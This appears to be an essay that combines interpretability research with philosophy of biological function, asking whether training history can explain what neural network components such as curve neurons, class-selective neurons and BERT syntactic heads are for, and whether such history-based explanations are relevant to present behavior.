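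Three conditions must hold for training to have kept w because the neuron responded to curves. First, the neuron must have responded to curves during the period in question, not only at the end of training. Second, the response must have lowered the loss at that time, which requires later layers to have used it. Third, this benefit must explain the weight's value, so if responding to curves had not helped, the updates would have given w a different value.

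We can split the average gradient by example to measure which examples caused a weight to change. In a batch of 100 images, suppose 10 show wheels, with x = 2 and ∂L/∂a = −0.5 on each. On the other 90, x = 0.1 and ∂L/∂a = 0.02. The average gradient is −0.098, and the wheel images alone contribute −0.1. The weight therefore grows on this step because of what the neuron does on wheel images, while the other images make the increase very slightly smaller.

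"Kept" also implies that something would otherwise have removed the component. A weight that no update touches stays the same by default, so it would be odd to credit training with keeping it. In practice, the randomness of the batches disturbs weights, and so does weight decay, a common rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step. But decay can be slow, so useless weights can survive for a long time. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay setting of 0.0001, both ordinary choices, a weight loses one part in 100,000 per step, and one that no longer helps would take about 69,000 steps to halve.

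### The case for looking at earlier checkpoints

The best-known argument for studying training history is interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra's essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient in 2023. We know from how cuckoos evolved that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick has been tricked, but for centuries Europeans thought it was being a gracious host. Saphra thinks interpretability researchers make a similar mistake when they look only at the finished model and tell a story about what each part is for.

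The essay describes several ways an account of what a component was selected for can go wrong, none of which is visible in a single checkpoint. A component may be a vestige, like the human tailbone, or a side effect that never mattered, as much of our DNA seems to be. Components can also depend on earlier ones, as complex eyes depended on simple light sensing, or compete with each other, as when an animal with a good nose comes to rely less on its eyes.

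Saphra gives an example from her own work. She and her coauthors trained text classifiers repeatedly from different random starting points and found that the finished models fell into clusters, which handled new kinds of text differently. They suspected that training runs became trapped in one cluster or another, but the worse cluster might just have contained slower runs that would eventually have joined the better one. By looking at several checkpoints, they found that models near the center of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some other models moved to the better cluster.

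Saphra thinks training history is still needed even when researchers can ablate components in the finished model. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she says that switching off a neuron may ruin a model's French only because the neuron interacts strongly with the rest of the model. If a structure is responsible for an ability, we would expect them to arise together during training, and checkpoints can show whether they did.

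She accepts that studies of finished models can establish that particular neurons activate when particular properties are present, or that some information remains accessible inside a model. She also accepts that observing training is not enough to support causal claims, which need interventions, and that gradient descent is not literally evolution. She proposes only that researchers repeat their analyses at a few earlier checkpoints.

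Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) go further in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a position paper co-written by Saphra. They argue that a science of AI should explain why a model developed a behavior, not only why it produced a certain output. An account of the training process can apply to every model the process produces, unlike an account of one finished model's weights. They cite work that compared circuits across checkpoints and found that the overall mechanism stayed the same while the neurons involved kept changing. They therefore say that a label such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is at the wrong level of description.

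That seems too strong for someone whose job is to label one model. The label may be true of neuron 347 in this model and useful for predicting what the model will do, even if a different neuron would have had that role in another training run. Biderman and colleagues concede that explaining a particular output is useful for product assurance and legal compliance, and that developers often have to fix harmful behavior after training without waiting for a theory. Whether a component's past helps *explain* what it does now is a separate question from whether that past is good evidence.

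### Checkpoints, ablations and retraining

Neural networks are unusually well suited to historical study because researchers can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value during training, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. But researchers often lack access to these records. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely release checkpoints from the middle of training, and that outsiders even more rarely see more than one run of a large model.

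Someone who has the checkpoints can proceed roughly as follows:

1. Apply the same test of the component's response at several checkpoints, including step 0, before any training. If the response is already there at step 0, training didn't create it, though it may have kept it.
2. Ablate the component at each checkpoint and measure the rise in the loss. This gives its present role at each moment, and shows whether the role grew, shrank or changed.
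3. Work out how much of the fall in the loss came from changes in the component's weights, and on which examples.
4. Change the data, or prevent the component from forming for a while, and train again from several random starting points.

The steps are listed from least to most work and, broadly, from weaker to stronger evidence. The early steps can show that a component formed at the same time as an ability. Only retraining can show what happens when the component cannot form, or when the thing it responds to is no longer useful.

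### Crediting the fall in the loss to weights

For the third step, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, developed a method called loss change allocation. At each training step t, every weight wᵢ receives the credit

Aₜ,ᵢ = (∂L/∂wᵢ) · (wᵢ at step t+1 − wᵢ at step t)

where L is the loss on the whole training set. If the gradient is 0.5 and the weight moves by −0.02, the credit is −0.01, meaning that the move lowered the loss by about 0.01. A positive number means that the move made things worse. A weight that moves where the gradient is zero gets no credit, and neither does one with a large gradient that stays still. Because the credits are in the same units as the loss, one can add them up over all the weights of a neuron and over any stretch of training, and the total over all weights and steps should equal the overall change in the loss.

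The simple formula is badly inaccurate in practice because the gradient changes during each step. In the networks that Lan and colleagues tested, it overstated the fall in the loss by between 75 and about 4,250 percent. They instead averaged the gradients at the start, middle and end of the step, weighted 1, 4 and 1, and calculated more gradients where necessary. This brought the total error below 1 percent. The method requires gradients over the entire training set, which is why they used only small image classifiers.

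Their results are a reason not to read much into any single step. On average over a run, only 50 to 58 percent of the weights helped at each step, and most individual weights helped about half the time. In one network, the first and last layers raised the loss overall in all ten runs. Freezing the last layer at its random starting values improved training. The researchers think the layer reacted slightly too late to changes in the others. The fact that a component changed during training therefore doesn't prove that the change was useful.

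Loss change allocation may show that changes to a neuron's weights lowered the loss without showing which effect of those changes was responsible, such as a better response to curves. Splitting the loss by type of example helps, as Lan and colleagues did for the ten classes in their datasets. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split changes in the loss along chosen directions in the space of weights, then grouped examples whose loss changed in similar ways. In models trained on arithmetic and on English, some groups improved suddenly while the overall loss fell smoothly. A component that forms during one of these sudden improvements is a good candidate for its cause.

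Researchers can also start from a component and look for the training examples that shaped it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) does this by adapting influence functions to the weights of a single component. Influence functions are a statistical tool for estimating what would change if a particular training example counted for more. A claim about a component's history concerns what an example contributed in the actual training run. Biderman and colleagues warn that researchers using data attribution methods often confuse this with what the example would contribute on average if they reshuffled the data and trained again.

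### When directions form

Following one component through training is harder than it sounds, because the direction that encodes a feature at step 5,000 may not encode it at step 50,000. A crosscoder gets around this by training a single sparse dictionary on many checkpoints at once. It combines the activations that an input x produces at all the checkpoints into one shared list of strengths fᵢ(x), and uses the list to rebuild the activations of each checkpoint θ:

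a^θ(x) ≈ b^θ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ^θ

All checkpoints share the same strengths, but each has its own directions dᵢ^θ. The crosscoder's training penalizes long directions, so dᵢ^θ shrinks almost to zero at checkpoints where it isn't needed. Its length therefore indicates how strongly the component is present at each checkpoint.

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to two Pythia language models, using 32 of the 154 released checkpoints of each, from step 0 to step 143,000. Some directions were already present at step 0, when the weights were random. These weakened abruptly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and usually lasted for more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. Before step 1,000, the models were mainly learning how common each word is and which words tend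 to follow which.

More complicated directions tended to form later, though the relationship was loose. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 directions from 1 to 5, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with when each direction was strongest. Directions that respond to the previous word appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those involved in continuing a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

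The directions also rotated during training. For most of them, the direction before step 1,000 was almost at right angles to the one afterwards. A crosscoder treats the earlier and later directions as one component because they respond to the same inputs, so the claim that a component has a continuous history partly reflects the method. Someone who tracked a fixed direction or neuron might find that its function had changed.

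These dates show when a direction formed, but not why. To connect directions with abilities, Ge and colleagues estimated how much each direction contributed to choosing the right verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Directions for plural nouns came first, followed by directions for phrases like "near the desk" that separate the subject from its verb. Three of these later directions were each the largest contributor at different points in training. The model kept the ability while the components supporting it changed, so when an ability appeared is a poor guide to when its current components formed. Ge and colleagues note that they studied only one family of models and fairly simple tasks.

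### Class-selective neurons

The most detailed case of a suspected vestige comes from image classifiers. Even in their early layers, these networks contain neurons that respond mostly to one class of image, such as cats. Researchers measure this with a selectivity index:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has an index of 0.5, and one that responds only to cats has an index of 1.

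Ablation experiments have suggested that a network does not necessarily rely on a cat-selective neuron to recognize cats. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) reviews this work. Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that a neuron's selectivity was unrelated, or even negatively related, to how much it mattered for accuracy on new images. Zhou and colleagues found in the same year that removing selective neurons can lower accuracy on particular classes, but that gains on other classes can leave overall accuracy unchanged. In 2020 Leavitt and Morcos added a penalty on selectivity to the loss. Many networks trained this way did as well as networks trained without the penalty, and some did better.

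Ranadive and colleagues asked why training produces these neurons if networks can do without them. They trained ResNet-50, a classifier with four successive modules of layers, on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the data. They then removed neurons from one module at a time, either in random order or starting with the most selective. In the first three modules, removing selective neurons did less damage than removing random ones. It did more damage only in the last module, which sorts images into classes.

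Across the checkpoints, selectivity rose sharply in every module during the first epoch. Over the next few epochs it dropped steeply in the first three modules, though not to zero, and stayed high in the last. Ablating selective neurons also did more damage in the early epochs than later. This difference was clear in two of the first three modules and weaker in the third.

The researchers then added a strong penalty on selectivity in those three modules. When the penalty applied from the start, accuracy was lower throughout training. When it began at epoch 5, after the spike, the network did almost as well as a normal one, and starting it at epoch 1 was nearly as harmless. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective neurons in the finished network are left over from a brief period when they were necessary. They suggest that the network is nearly linear at first, so later layers can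 use class information from early layers as a crude shortcut, but they say the mechanism remains unknown.

The evidence for the later half of this account is good, because suppressing selectivity after the first epoch does little harm, so the network no longer needs much of it. The evidence that selective neurons were useful at the start is weaker. At every epoch, including the earliest, removing random neurons did more damage than removing selective ones. Many kinds of interference during the first epoch also do lasting harm. A mild penalty on selectivity from the start made little difference, while strongly encouraging selectivity in the first epochs also made the network worse, so perhaps any strong disturbance then would have. The main results also average over whole modules, so they don't establish that the neurons selective at the end are the same ones that were selective in the first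 epoch.

Later accounts sometimes simplify the result. Saphra told Quanta that preventing selective neurons from developing improves a network's performance. That fits some of Leavitt and Morcos's results, but Ranadive and colleagues found that strongly suppressing these neurons from the start made performance worse. Biderman and colleagues write that selective neurons "damage model performance", a claim also based on Leavitt and Morcos. Ranadive's ablations show only that removing selective neurons hurts performance less than removing random ones.

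### Changing when a structure appears

Transformers, the networks behind language models, contain attention heads. When a head processes a word, it gives each of the other words a weight that determines how much information it takes from that word. In BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, some heads specialize in grammatical relations. For example, one head might give a high weight to a verb's object when it processes the verb, and another might give a high weight to a noun's adjective when it processes the noun. Researchers had found these heads by observing finished models, and had shown that removing them hurt the model's performance more than removing other heads.

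In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) questioned whether BERT needed this structure. Across training runs from different random starting points, models with more of it were not better at grammar. The structure might be a *spandrel*, the biologist's word for a side effect that looks like an adaptation (the human chin may be one). Or it might be a vestige that had become so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it did damage anyway.

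They first looked at checkpoints. The structure appeared suddenly, just as the loss fell steeply. Shortly afterwards, the model became much better at BLiMP, a test in which it must prefer a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. We would expect this order if the ability depended on the structure, but we would also expect it if something else caused both and affected the structure first.

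To test this, Chen and colleagues changed the loss:

L = L_words + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

L_words is the ordinary loss for predicting missing words, and γ(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the largest attention weight between two grammatically connected words. A positive λ discourages the structure, and a negative one encourages it. They trained three models under each condition, with these average results after 100,000 steps:

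| Grammatical attention | Loss on missing words | BLiMP accuracy | Average score on GLUE, a set of language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

When Chen and colleagues suppressed the structure throughout training, the jump in grammatical ability never occurred. This is much better evidence that the ability depends on the structure than ablating the finished model would be, because the network had all of training to find another solution. It did find a partial one, since its accuracy of 0.67 was well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model eventually discovers other ways to represent some of what it needs.

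The suppressed models also showed an early improvement of their own, at around step 6,000, which suggests that the structure competes with another useful strategy. Brief suppression let this other strategy develop first and slightly improved the model, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. If the suppression went on too long, the structure never appeared suddenly as it usually does. Ending the suppression in the middle of the early improvement produced the worst models.

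These results still don't show what training selected the heads for. Besides preventing specialized heads from forming, the penalty discourages *any* head from attending strongly to grammatically related words, so it may hurt grammar by cutting off information that any solution would need. The experiment supports the claim that attention to grammatical neighbors helps grammar develop, but to establish which effect of a particular head accounts for its weights, one would need to split the head's gradients by type of sentence.

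### Two cues that occur together

Even a complete record of training may not single out one effect. Suppose a neuron should output 1 for pictures that contain a curve and −1 for those that don't. It receives two cues. The curve cue c is 1 or −1 depending on whether there is a curve, and the color cue g is 1 or −1 depending on whether the object is gray. The neuron's output is

a = w_c · c + w_g · g

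Both kinds of picture are equally common, and the loss is half the average squared error. Training starts with both weights at zero and uses a learning rate of 0.1.

In the first version, the cues agree in 95 percent of the training pictures: curved things are gray, and other things are not. They disagree in the remaining 5 percent, equally often in each direction. The gradients are

∂L/∂w_c = 0.9w_g − (1 − w_c)

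∂L/∂w_g = w_g − 0.9(1 − w_c)

where 0.9 is 0.95 minus 0.05. Training then goes like this:

| Step | Curve weight | Gray weight | Loss | Loss with gray weight set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.336 | 0.405 |
| 15 | 0.549 | 0.409 | 0.019 | 0.102 |
| 100 | 0.817 | 0.183 | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| 500 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

At first the neuron learns both cues almost equally. By step 15 its error is 0.04 on the ordinary pictures but 0.86 on the exceptions. From then on, the exceptions lower the gray weight more than the ordinary pictures raise it, so the weight falls back toward zero. The record shows that the response to gray was a temporary aid and training selected the neuron for detecting curves.

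Loss change allocation would still give the gray weight about 41 percent of the credit for the total fall in the loss, even though the finished neuron ignores gray. That credit is accurate, because the gray weight did help during training, but it would badly mislead anyone who used it to infer what the neuron does now.

In the second version, the cues agree in every training picture. The two gradients are now the same at every step:

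∂L/∂w_c = ∂L/∂w_g = w_c + w_g − 1

Both weights rise together to 0.5. Each receives half the credit, and at every checkpoint, setting one to zero does as much damage as setting the other to zero. Splitting the gradient by example doesn't help either, because no example contains one cue without the other. Everything that happened to one cue also happened to the other, so no further evidence about this run could show that training selected the neuron for curves and not for gray.

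If w_c began at 0.3 and w_g at −0.1, they would finish at 0.7 and 0.3, because equal gradients preserve the initial gap of 0.4. The trained neuron would then respond more to curves, but only because of its random starting weights.

Researchers can still find out what the neuron responds to now by showing it a gray square. Retraining the network on pictures that separate the cues would show what training selects for in the new run, but it wouldn't settle what training selected for in the original run.

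Philosophers call this the indeterminacy problem, and the dispute over what the frog's state represents is one case of it. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga discusses another, the neurons that make a dragonfly chase a small moving target. If dragonflies ate only mosquitoes, their prey would also all be small, black and nutritious, and any of these properties could help explain why the neurons were useful. Saying that the neurons represent all of the properties at once is a definite answer, but a strange one that no biologist would use.

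As Artiga notes, Sober's distinction between selection and selection for doesn't solve this problem. It works for the heart because thumping did nothing for survival, but the mosquito's being small and its being nutritious both contributed to the dragonfly's success. Artiga separates this problem from a second one, about the chain of causes that makes the neurons fire. The mosquito casts a pattern of light on the eye, and one might say that the neurons detect the pattern. Millikan's appeal to the signal's consumer helps here, since digestion requires a mosquito and not a pattern of light, but it doesn't help to choose among properties of the mosquito itself.

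In networks, the difficulty is often less severe, because researchers can search the training data for examples that have one property without the other. For example, many photographs contain curves without short lines crossing them, so researchers could in principle use training history to determine why InceptionV1's curve neurons also respond slightly to such lines. If a search finds no such examples, an accurate label would mention both properties, as in "curved or gray, which always went together in training".

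### Which stretch of training counts

What training selected a component for may depend on the period being considered. In the first version of the example, training raised the gray weight up to step 15 because gray was a useful sign of a curve, then lowered it because gray was misleading. The first 15 steps therefore explain why the neuron ever responded to gray, while its recent-history function depends on the later steps, when training favored only the response to curves.

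Godfrey-Smith preferred recent history in biology because old functions lapse, and the same seems to happen in networks. The experiments on class-selective neurons can be read as testing two periods. Suppressing selectivity from the start tests whether it matters to early training, while suppressing it from epoch 5 tests whether anything still depends on it. Very little does. If selectivity in the early modules had a function in the first epoch, it seems to have none based on recent history.

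A common objection to the recent-history view is that a trait may have lasted simply because no alternatives arose, in which case no recent selection gave it a function. This objection is serious for networks because developers usually reduce the learning rate toward the end of training, so the weights hardly move and a useless component may survive along with the useful ones. Loss change allocation can't tell them apart, because it attributes no change in loss to a weight that doesn't move, however much the network depends on it.

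A more direct test would be to damage the component at a late checkpoint, resume training at a normal learning rate, and see whether it comes back. If it comes back only when its effect lowers the loss, then training was at least disposed to maintain it for that effect. But this is evidence about what training would have done, and someone who thinks only the actual history matters could object that no such repair took place in the original run.

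The choice of period is especially important for language models, because developers usually train them in stages with different goals. A component may have formed because it helped predict the next word, then survived later training because it helped produce answers that people rated highly. "Training selected it for X" is therefore ambiguous unless we name the stage.

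## Whether past selection can explain present behavior

Suppose a researcher has every checkpoint and establishes that, late in training, a neuron kept its weights because it detected curves. The explanatory relevance objection is that this still doesn't explain anything the finished network does. The current weights and the input together determine the output, so how the weights arose seems irrelevant. If the objection succeeds, historical functions may still interest people who study training, but they have no place in explaining a model's behavior.

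### The objection as an argument

Let θ be the weights of a finished model that its developers no longer change, x an input, y the output, and H the whole history of training. The objection runs:

1. For fixed weights and a fixed input, history makes no difference to the output: P(y | x, θ, H) = P(y | x, θ).
2. Whatever makes no difference to the output for fixed weights and a fixed input does nothing to explain the output.
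3. So history does nothing to explain the output.

P(y | x, θ) is the probability of the output y given the input x and the weights θ. An image classifier normally gives the same answer for the same image, so the probability is 0 or 1. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and a program then draws one at random. In both cases, learning about the training history H would not change the probability, so statisticians say that x and θ "screen off" H from y.

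Premise 1 is true of a frozen model as long as θ includes everything else the program uses, such as the network's layout and any stored text it looks up. Some systems keep updating their weights while people use them, but the weights at the moment of each output still screen off everything that happened before.

The neuron described earlier, which we can call the curve-task neuron, learned to detect curves from a curve cue c and a color cue g. When the two cues agreed in every training picture, both of its weights ended at 0.5. Suppose another team trains a neuron of the same form, the average-task neuron, to output the average of the two cues, using pictures in which shape and color vary independently. Its weights also end at 0.5.

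A gray square has c = −1 and g = 1, so each neuron outputs 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0. This is wrong for the curve task, where the output should be −1, but correct for the average task. Anyone can calculate the 0 without knowing which neuron they have.

### The charge that historical content is idle

Philosophers have raised the same objection against teleosemantics. If what a state represents depends on its history, and its history makes no difference to what it now causes, then its content looks like an *epiphenomenon*, a by-product with no effects. Saidel (2001), in *Teleosemantics and the Epiphenomenality of Content*, describes two overlapping challenges in fitting the mind into the natural world: showing how content could be part of that world, and doing so while keeping content among the causes of behavior. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, lists Saidel,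 Polger, Bickhard and Bauer as critics who think historical theories leave content without causal or explanatory power.

*It Is What You Think* (Lalor, 1997) recounts how philosophers often illustrate the worry with money. A shop accepts a $20 bill because of how it looks. A good counterfeit looks the same and buys the same goods, so the origin that makes a bill genuine doesn't seem to explain the sale. Fred Dretske, who defended the explanatory value of content, gave the example of a brick that breaks a window, where the brick's coming from Hoboken doesn't explain the break. He conceded that content doesn't explain why one particular inner event causes another, because an otherwise identical event without that content would have had the same effects. Premise 1 is the same claim, applied to weights instead of brain events.

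Bernache (2025), in *An epiphenomenalist argument against output theories of mental content*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. On Millikan's and Shea's theories, an inner state gets its content from how the system uses it. Bernache argues that because the use comes first, the content can't explain it. This seems weaker than the argument from screening off. On a historical theory, past uses fix a state's content, so the content is already in place when the system uses the state today. Bernache's point applies at most to the period when the use began. But coming before today's behavior doesn't make content a cause of it, so the original worry remains.

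### Why the second premise is too strong

A girl has a rash because she caught measles from her cousin. The present state of her body screens off the cousin, since a girl in exactly that state would have the same rash however she got into it. Premise 2 then implies that catching measles from her cousin doesn't help explain the rash. The same reasoning would imply that sparks don't help explain fires, and would rule out almost every other cause that acts through intermediate steps.

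If premise 2 is a general principle about explanation, it would also rule out explanations that cite present roles, which the objector wants to keep. In InceptionV1, the activations in the last layer before the output, together with the output weights, determine the network's answer. If we hold those activations fixed, the answer stays the same whether or not the curve neuron 3b:379 fired earlier, and whatever was in the picture. Premise 2 would then imply that neither the neuron nor the picture helps explain why the network's answer was "clock".

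Something can therefore be screened off from an outcome and still be one of its causes, though not everything screened off is a cause. Air pressure screens off a barometer's reading from the coming storm, and the reading doesn't cause the storm. We can distinguish the two kinds of case by asking what would happen if someone changed the earlier item and let everything after it respond. Forcing down the barometer's needle wouldn't bring a storm. Removing every curved object from InceptionV1's training pictures would almost certainly have changed its weights, and through them its outputs. In the ordinary sense of "cause", then, a network's training is one of the causes of what it does.

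The objector needs a narrower premise, one that concerns a particular kind of explanation. The best version of the argument is probably this:

1. A functional label is meant to help explain how the finished network produces its outputs.
2. To explain how a system produces its outputs is to describe what its parts now do and how they now fit together.
3. Training affects what the parts now do only by way of the present weights, so components with the same weights, in the same place in the same network, do the same thing whatever their histories.
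4. So a component's historical function is no part of what a functional label is meant to explain.

This argument doesn't rule out appeals to cousins or sparks, because they explain how something came about. It also doesn't rule out appeals to 3b:379, because its firing is a step in the process that leads to the output.

Some interpretability researchers describe their aims without referring to training history. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation faithful to a model, over some range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate states it describes match the model's activations layer by layer. Two networks with the same layout and weights have the same activations for the same input, so an explanation that is faithful to one is equally faithful to the other. Someone could therefore give a perfectly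 faithful explanation without knowing how either network was trained.

Ernst Mayr separated questions about how the parts of an organism work from questions about why evolution produced organisms built that way. When someone answers a "how" question with evolutionary history, biologists call it the phylogeny fallacy. Rama (2024) discusses this fallacy in connection with theories of content in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*. Rama observes that human hands evolved by natural selection but don't represent anything, so a history of selection can't be what sets beliefs apart from hands. And if one of two animals of the same species misperceives something that the other sees correctly, we have to explain the error by a present difference between them, such as a drug.

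The narrower argument is hard to fault as an account of how a network turns an input into an output. Most critics question its first premise by pointing to other things that a functional label might help explain.

### Triggering and structuring causes

*Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (Dretske, 2004) distinguishes two kinds of cause. A triggering cause is an event that the effect regularly follows. A structuring cause is whatever made the trigger produce that effect. For example, moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the structuring cause is the work of the people who built and programmed the computer so that the mouse would move the cursor. In a neural network, the input triggers the response, and training is a structuring cause because it made the network respond to that input as it does.

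Dretske used the distinction to argue that content helps explain why a kind of inner event causes a kind of movement in an animal, though not why a particular inner event caused a particular movement. Learning connects an inner state to a movement because the state carries information about some condition in the world, so that information is part of the reason the animal is wired as it is.

Gradient descent fits this description well. If a weight grew because the earlier unit was active on the right examples, and the unit was active on them because they contained curves, then the unit's correlation with curves is a structuring cause of the connection. The unit's content counts as a structuring cause only on a theory, like Dretske's, that makes this correlation part of content. A researcher could accept this explanation of the weight and remain undecided about whether the unit represented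 curves at the time.

The objector can answer that Dretske has changed the question. We asked why the neuron output 0 for this gray square, and he explains why it is the sort of neuron that responds to gray. Lalor, who unlike the objector believes that content matters, makes the same complaint. Anyone who defends content only as an explanation of general patterns has given up on explaining particular acts, which was our aim.

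Lalor's own solution is that the powers of a mental state depend on a person's surroundings as well as on the brain. A man who wants charcoal briquets can get them without being able to recognize one, because he can look up a dealer who knows what they are. This may help theories on which content depends on someone's present surroundings, but it does little for historical theories, on which content depends on things that no longer exist, such as a frog's ancestors.

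Lalor also discusses an argument by Colin Allen that applies more directly to networks. A counterfeit bill buys as much as a genuine one, but perhaps no bill would buy anything if most had not been genuine. Similarly, when something other than a curve makes 3b:379 fire, later layers respond as they would to a curve. They probably wouldn't respond that way if the neuron had never fired for curves during training. The argument seems correct, but it too explains why the network has a certain connection, not what the connection contributes on a given occasion.

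Dretske's distinction therefore limits the objection without refuting it. Two weights and two cues fully explain why the curve-task neuron output 0 for the gray square. Explaining why it responds to gray, when its trainers cared only about curves, requires a different fact, that every curved thing in the training pictures was gray. Nobody could find that fact in the weights, because the question is why the neuron has those weights. The average-task neuron has the same weights, but it responds to gray because its trainers wanted it to.

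People who ask why a model behaves as it does often want to know how training led to the behavior. If a classifier mistakes sheepdogs for wolves whenever there is snow on the ground, its engineers may already know that the network relies on snow. They also need to know that most wolves in the training pictures were standing in snow, because that tells them which pictures to collect.

### Shea on what content explains

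According to Shea, we cite the content of representations to explain why behavior succeeds or fails. Suppose a monkey has learned to choose the fuller of two buckets. Cells in its brain respond more strongly the more objects there are on one side, and it reaches for the side with the stronger response. The rewards it received during training made choosing the fuller bucket count as success. Whether the cells represent the numbers correctly helps explain why the monkey succeeds or fails.

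Shea argues that content would still have something to explain even if we could describe the whole causal chain from light on the retina to muscles in the arm, because that description would miss a pattern. The same number of objects can produce countless arrangements of light and sound, and the monkey can reach the same bucket by many movements. In a purely internal description, these are all separate cases. An explanation that mentions numbers and buckets groups them together, which Shea calls *bridging*. He compares the alternative to watching a teenager's thumbs during a video game without seeing the screen. The movements look random until we relate them to what is happening in the game.

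Bridging is not always possible. When someone fires a rifle, a finger moves the trigger, the trigger releases the firing pin, and the pin ignites the charge. Saying that the pin's movement represents the finger's movement would only relabel one step in the chain. The curve neuron is more like the monkey's brain cells. It responds to curves in many colors and textures, each a different array of pixel values. The word "curve" captures something these arrays share that a list of pixel values would obscure.

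Content might explain behavior in this way even if the firing of cells caused all of it. Shea uses Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's example of a square peg that won't go into a round hole. Particular bits of wood block the peg, but saying that it is square is more informative, since any square peg of that size would have stuck. Shea thinks it would be hasty to conclude that content has no causal power of its own, but his account doesn't depend on its having any.

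The objector can accept nearly all of this, because bridging is a fact about the present. Researchers can find out today which pixel patterns activate 3b:379 and what those patterns have in common. Shea's treatment of bacteria supports the point. Some bacteria line up with the Earth's magnetic field, which leads them toward water without oxygen. Natural selection favored this behavior, yet Shea denies that describing it in terms of representation would improve on a plain causal description. The bacteria don't reach the water by different means in different circumstances, so there is nothing to bridge. If behavior isn't flexible, content has nothing to explain, even when selection favored the behavior, and we can test for flexibility without knowing that history.

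That leaves the standard of success, which is where history enters Shea's theory. The philosopher Frances Egan has objected that once we know how an organism's inner states correlate with the world and with its behavior, calling them representations adds only a convenient gloss. Bernache reports that Shea replied that we need the notion of representation to understand why some of the outcomes a system reliably produces count as successes and others don't. He has a point, because the two neurons with weights of 0.5 have the same correlations with shape and color on any given set of pictures, and differ only in whether 0 is the right output for a gray square. But that difference doesn't help explain how either neuron produced 0. A standard of success might also come from something other than training, such as what people now use the network for.

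### Whether physiology already relies on history

Karen Neander, one of the main defenders of historical functions, thought that explanations of how bodies work already depend on them. Egan (2022) sets out and criticizes her argument in *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science*. Physiologists describe how a *normally* functioning immune system or heart works, and they distinguish what an organ is for from its other effects. Neander held that neuroscientists and psychologists use the same notion of function to explain perception, and that these functions are the effects natural selection favored. If she is right, historical functions belong in the kind of explanation that the narrower objection excludes them from.

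Egan doesn't dispute the claim about physiology, but she denies that it carries over to the sciences that treat the brain as an information processor, which are the closest to interpretability. Her main example is how toads recognize prey. Toads turn toward long shapes that move in the direction of their length, as worms do. Researchers traced this behavior to a class of cells in the midbrain, called T5-2, and worked out what activates the cells and how their activity makes the toad turn. Only after this work could anyone say what the cells had been selected for, and by then, Egan argues, the explanation of how toads recognize prey was essentially complete. In research on 3b:379, speculation about training also came last.

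Egan also denies that the difference between working properly and going wrong has to depend on the past. Suppose we interpret a device as an adding machine. If 57 and 43 put it into the state that stands for 99, it has made a mistake. If damage puts it into a state that stands for no number, it has malfunctioned. Both judgments follow from the interpretation, so we don't need to know the device's history to make them.

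But we can also interpret the device as correctly computing a function that gives 99 for 57 and 43 and the ordinary sum for every other pair. Egan can reply that a scientist starts with a task at which the system generally succeeds, such as adding, and asks how the system does it. Someone must still decide what the task is, and for the curve-task and average-task neurons, we can't tell from the weights. Egan therefore seems right that researchers can explain how a mechanism works without its history, but the standard for calling an output wrong has to come from outside the mechanism.

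Neander's argument is also weaker for networks than for hearts. Physiologists describe a normal heart partly because hearts differ and no textbook could cover every one. Someone who studies a single model can describe it as it is, including its oddities, without first deciding which are abnormal.

### Can selection explain an individual's traits?

Dretske's reply assumed that past selection can at least explain why an individual is built as it is. Elliott Sober denied this for natural selection in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, is careful about the wording of Sober's claim, which many critics overlook. Sober claims that selection can't explain why an individual has the traits it does rather than *that very individual* having different ones.

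On Sober's view, natural selection explains why a population consists mostly of animals with good eyesight, while an animal's genes and development explain why that animal sees well. On this view, selection is like an audition for a choir that admits only people who can sing a high C. The audition explains why everyone in the choir can sing the note, but not why any particular member can, because that person could sing it before auditioning.

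Neander replied that natural selection is cumulative. A complex eye requires many mutations. When a useful mutation spreads, more animals carry it, so the next useful mutation is more likely to arise in an animal that already has the first. Selection therefore influences which kinds of animals come into existence, as well as which ones survive. A defender of Sober can accept this and reply that the claim is about individual animals. If selection had gone differently, different animals would have been born, so it doesn't follow that *this* animal would have had worse eyes.

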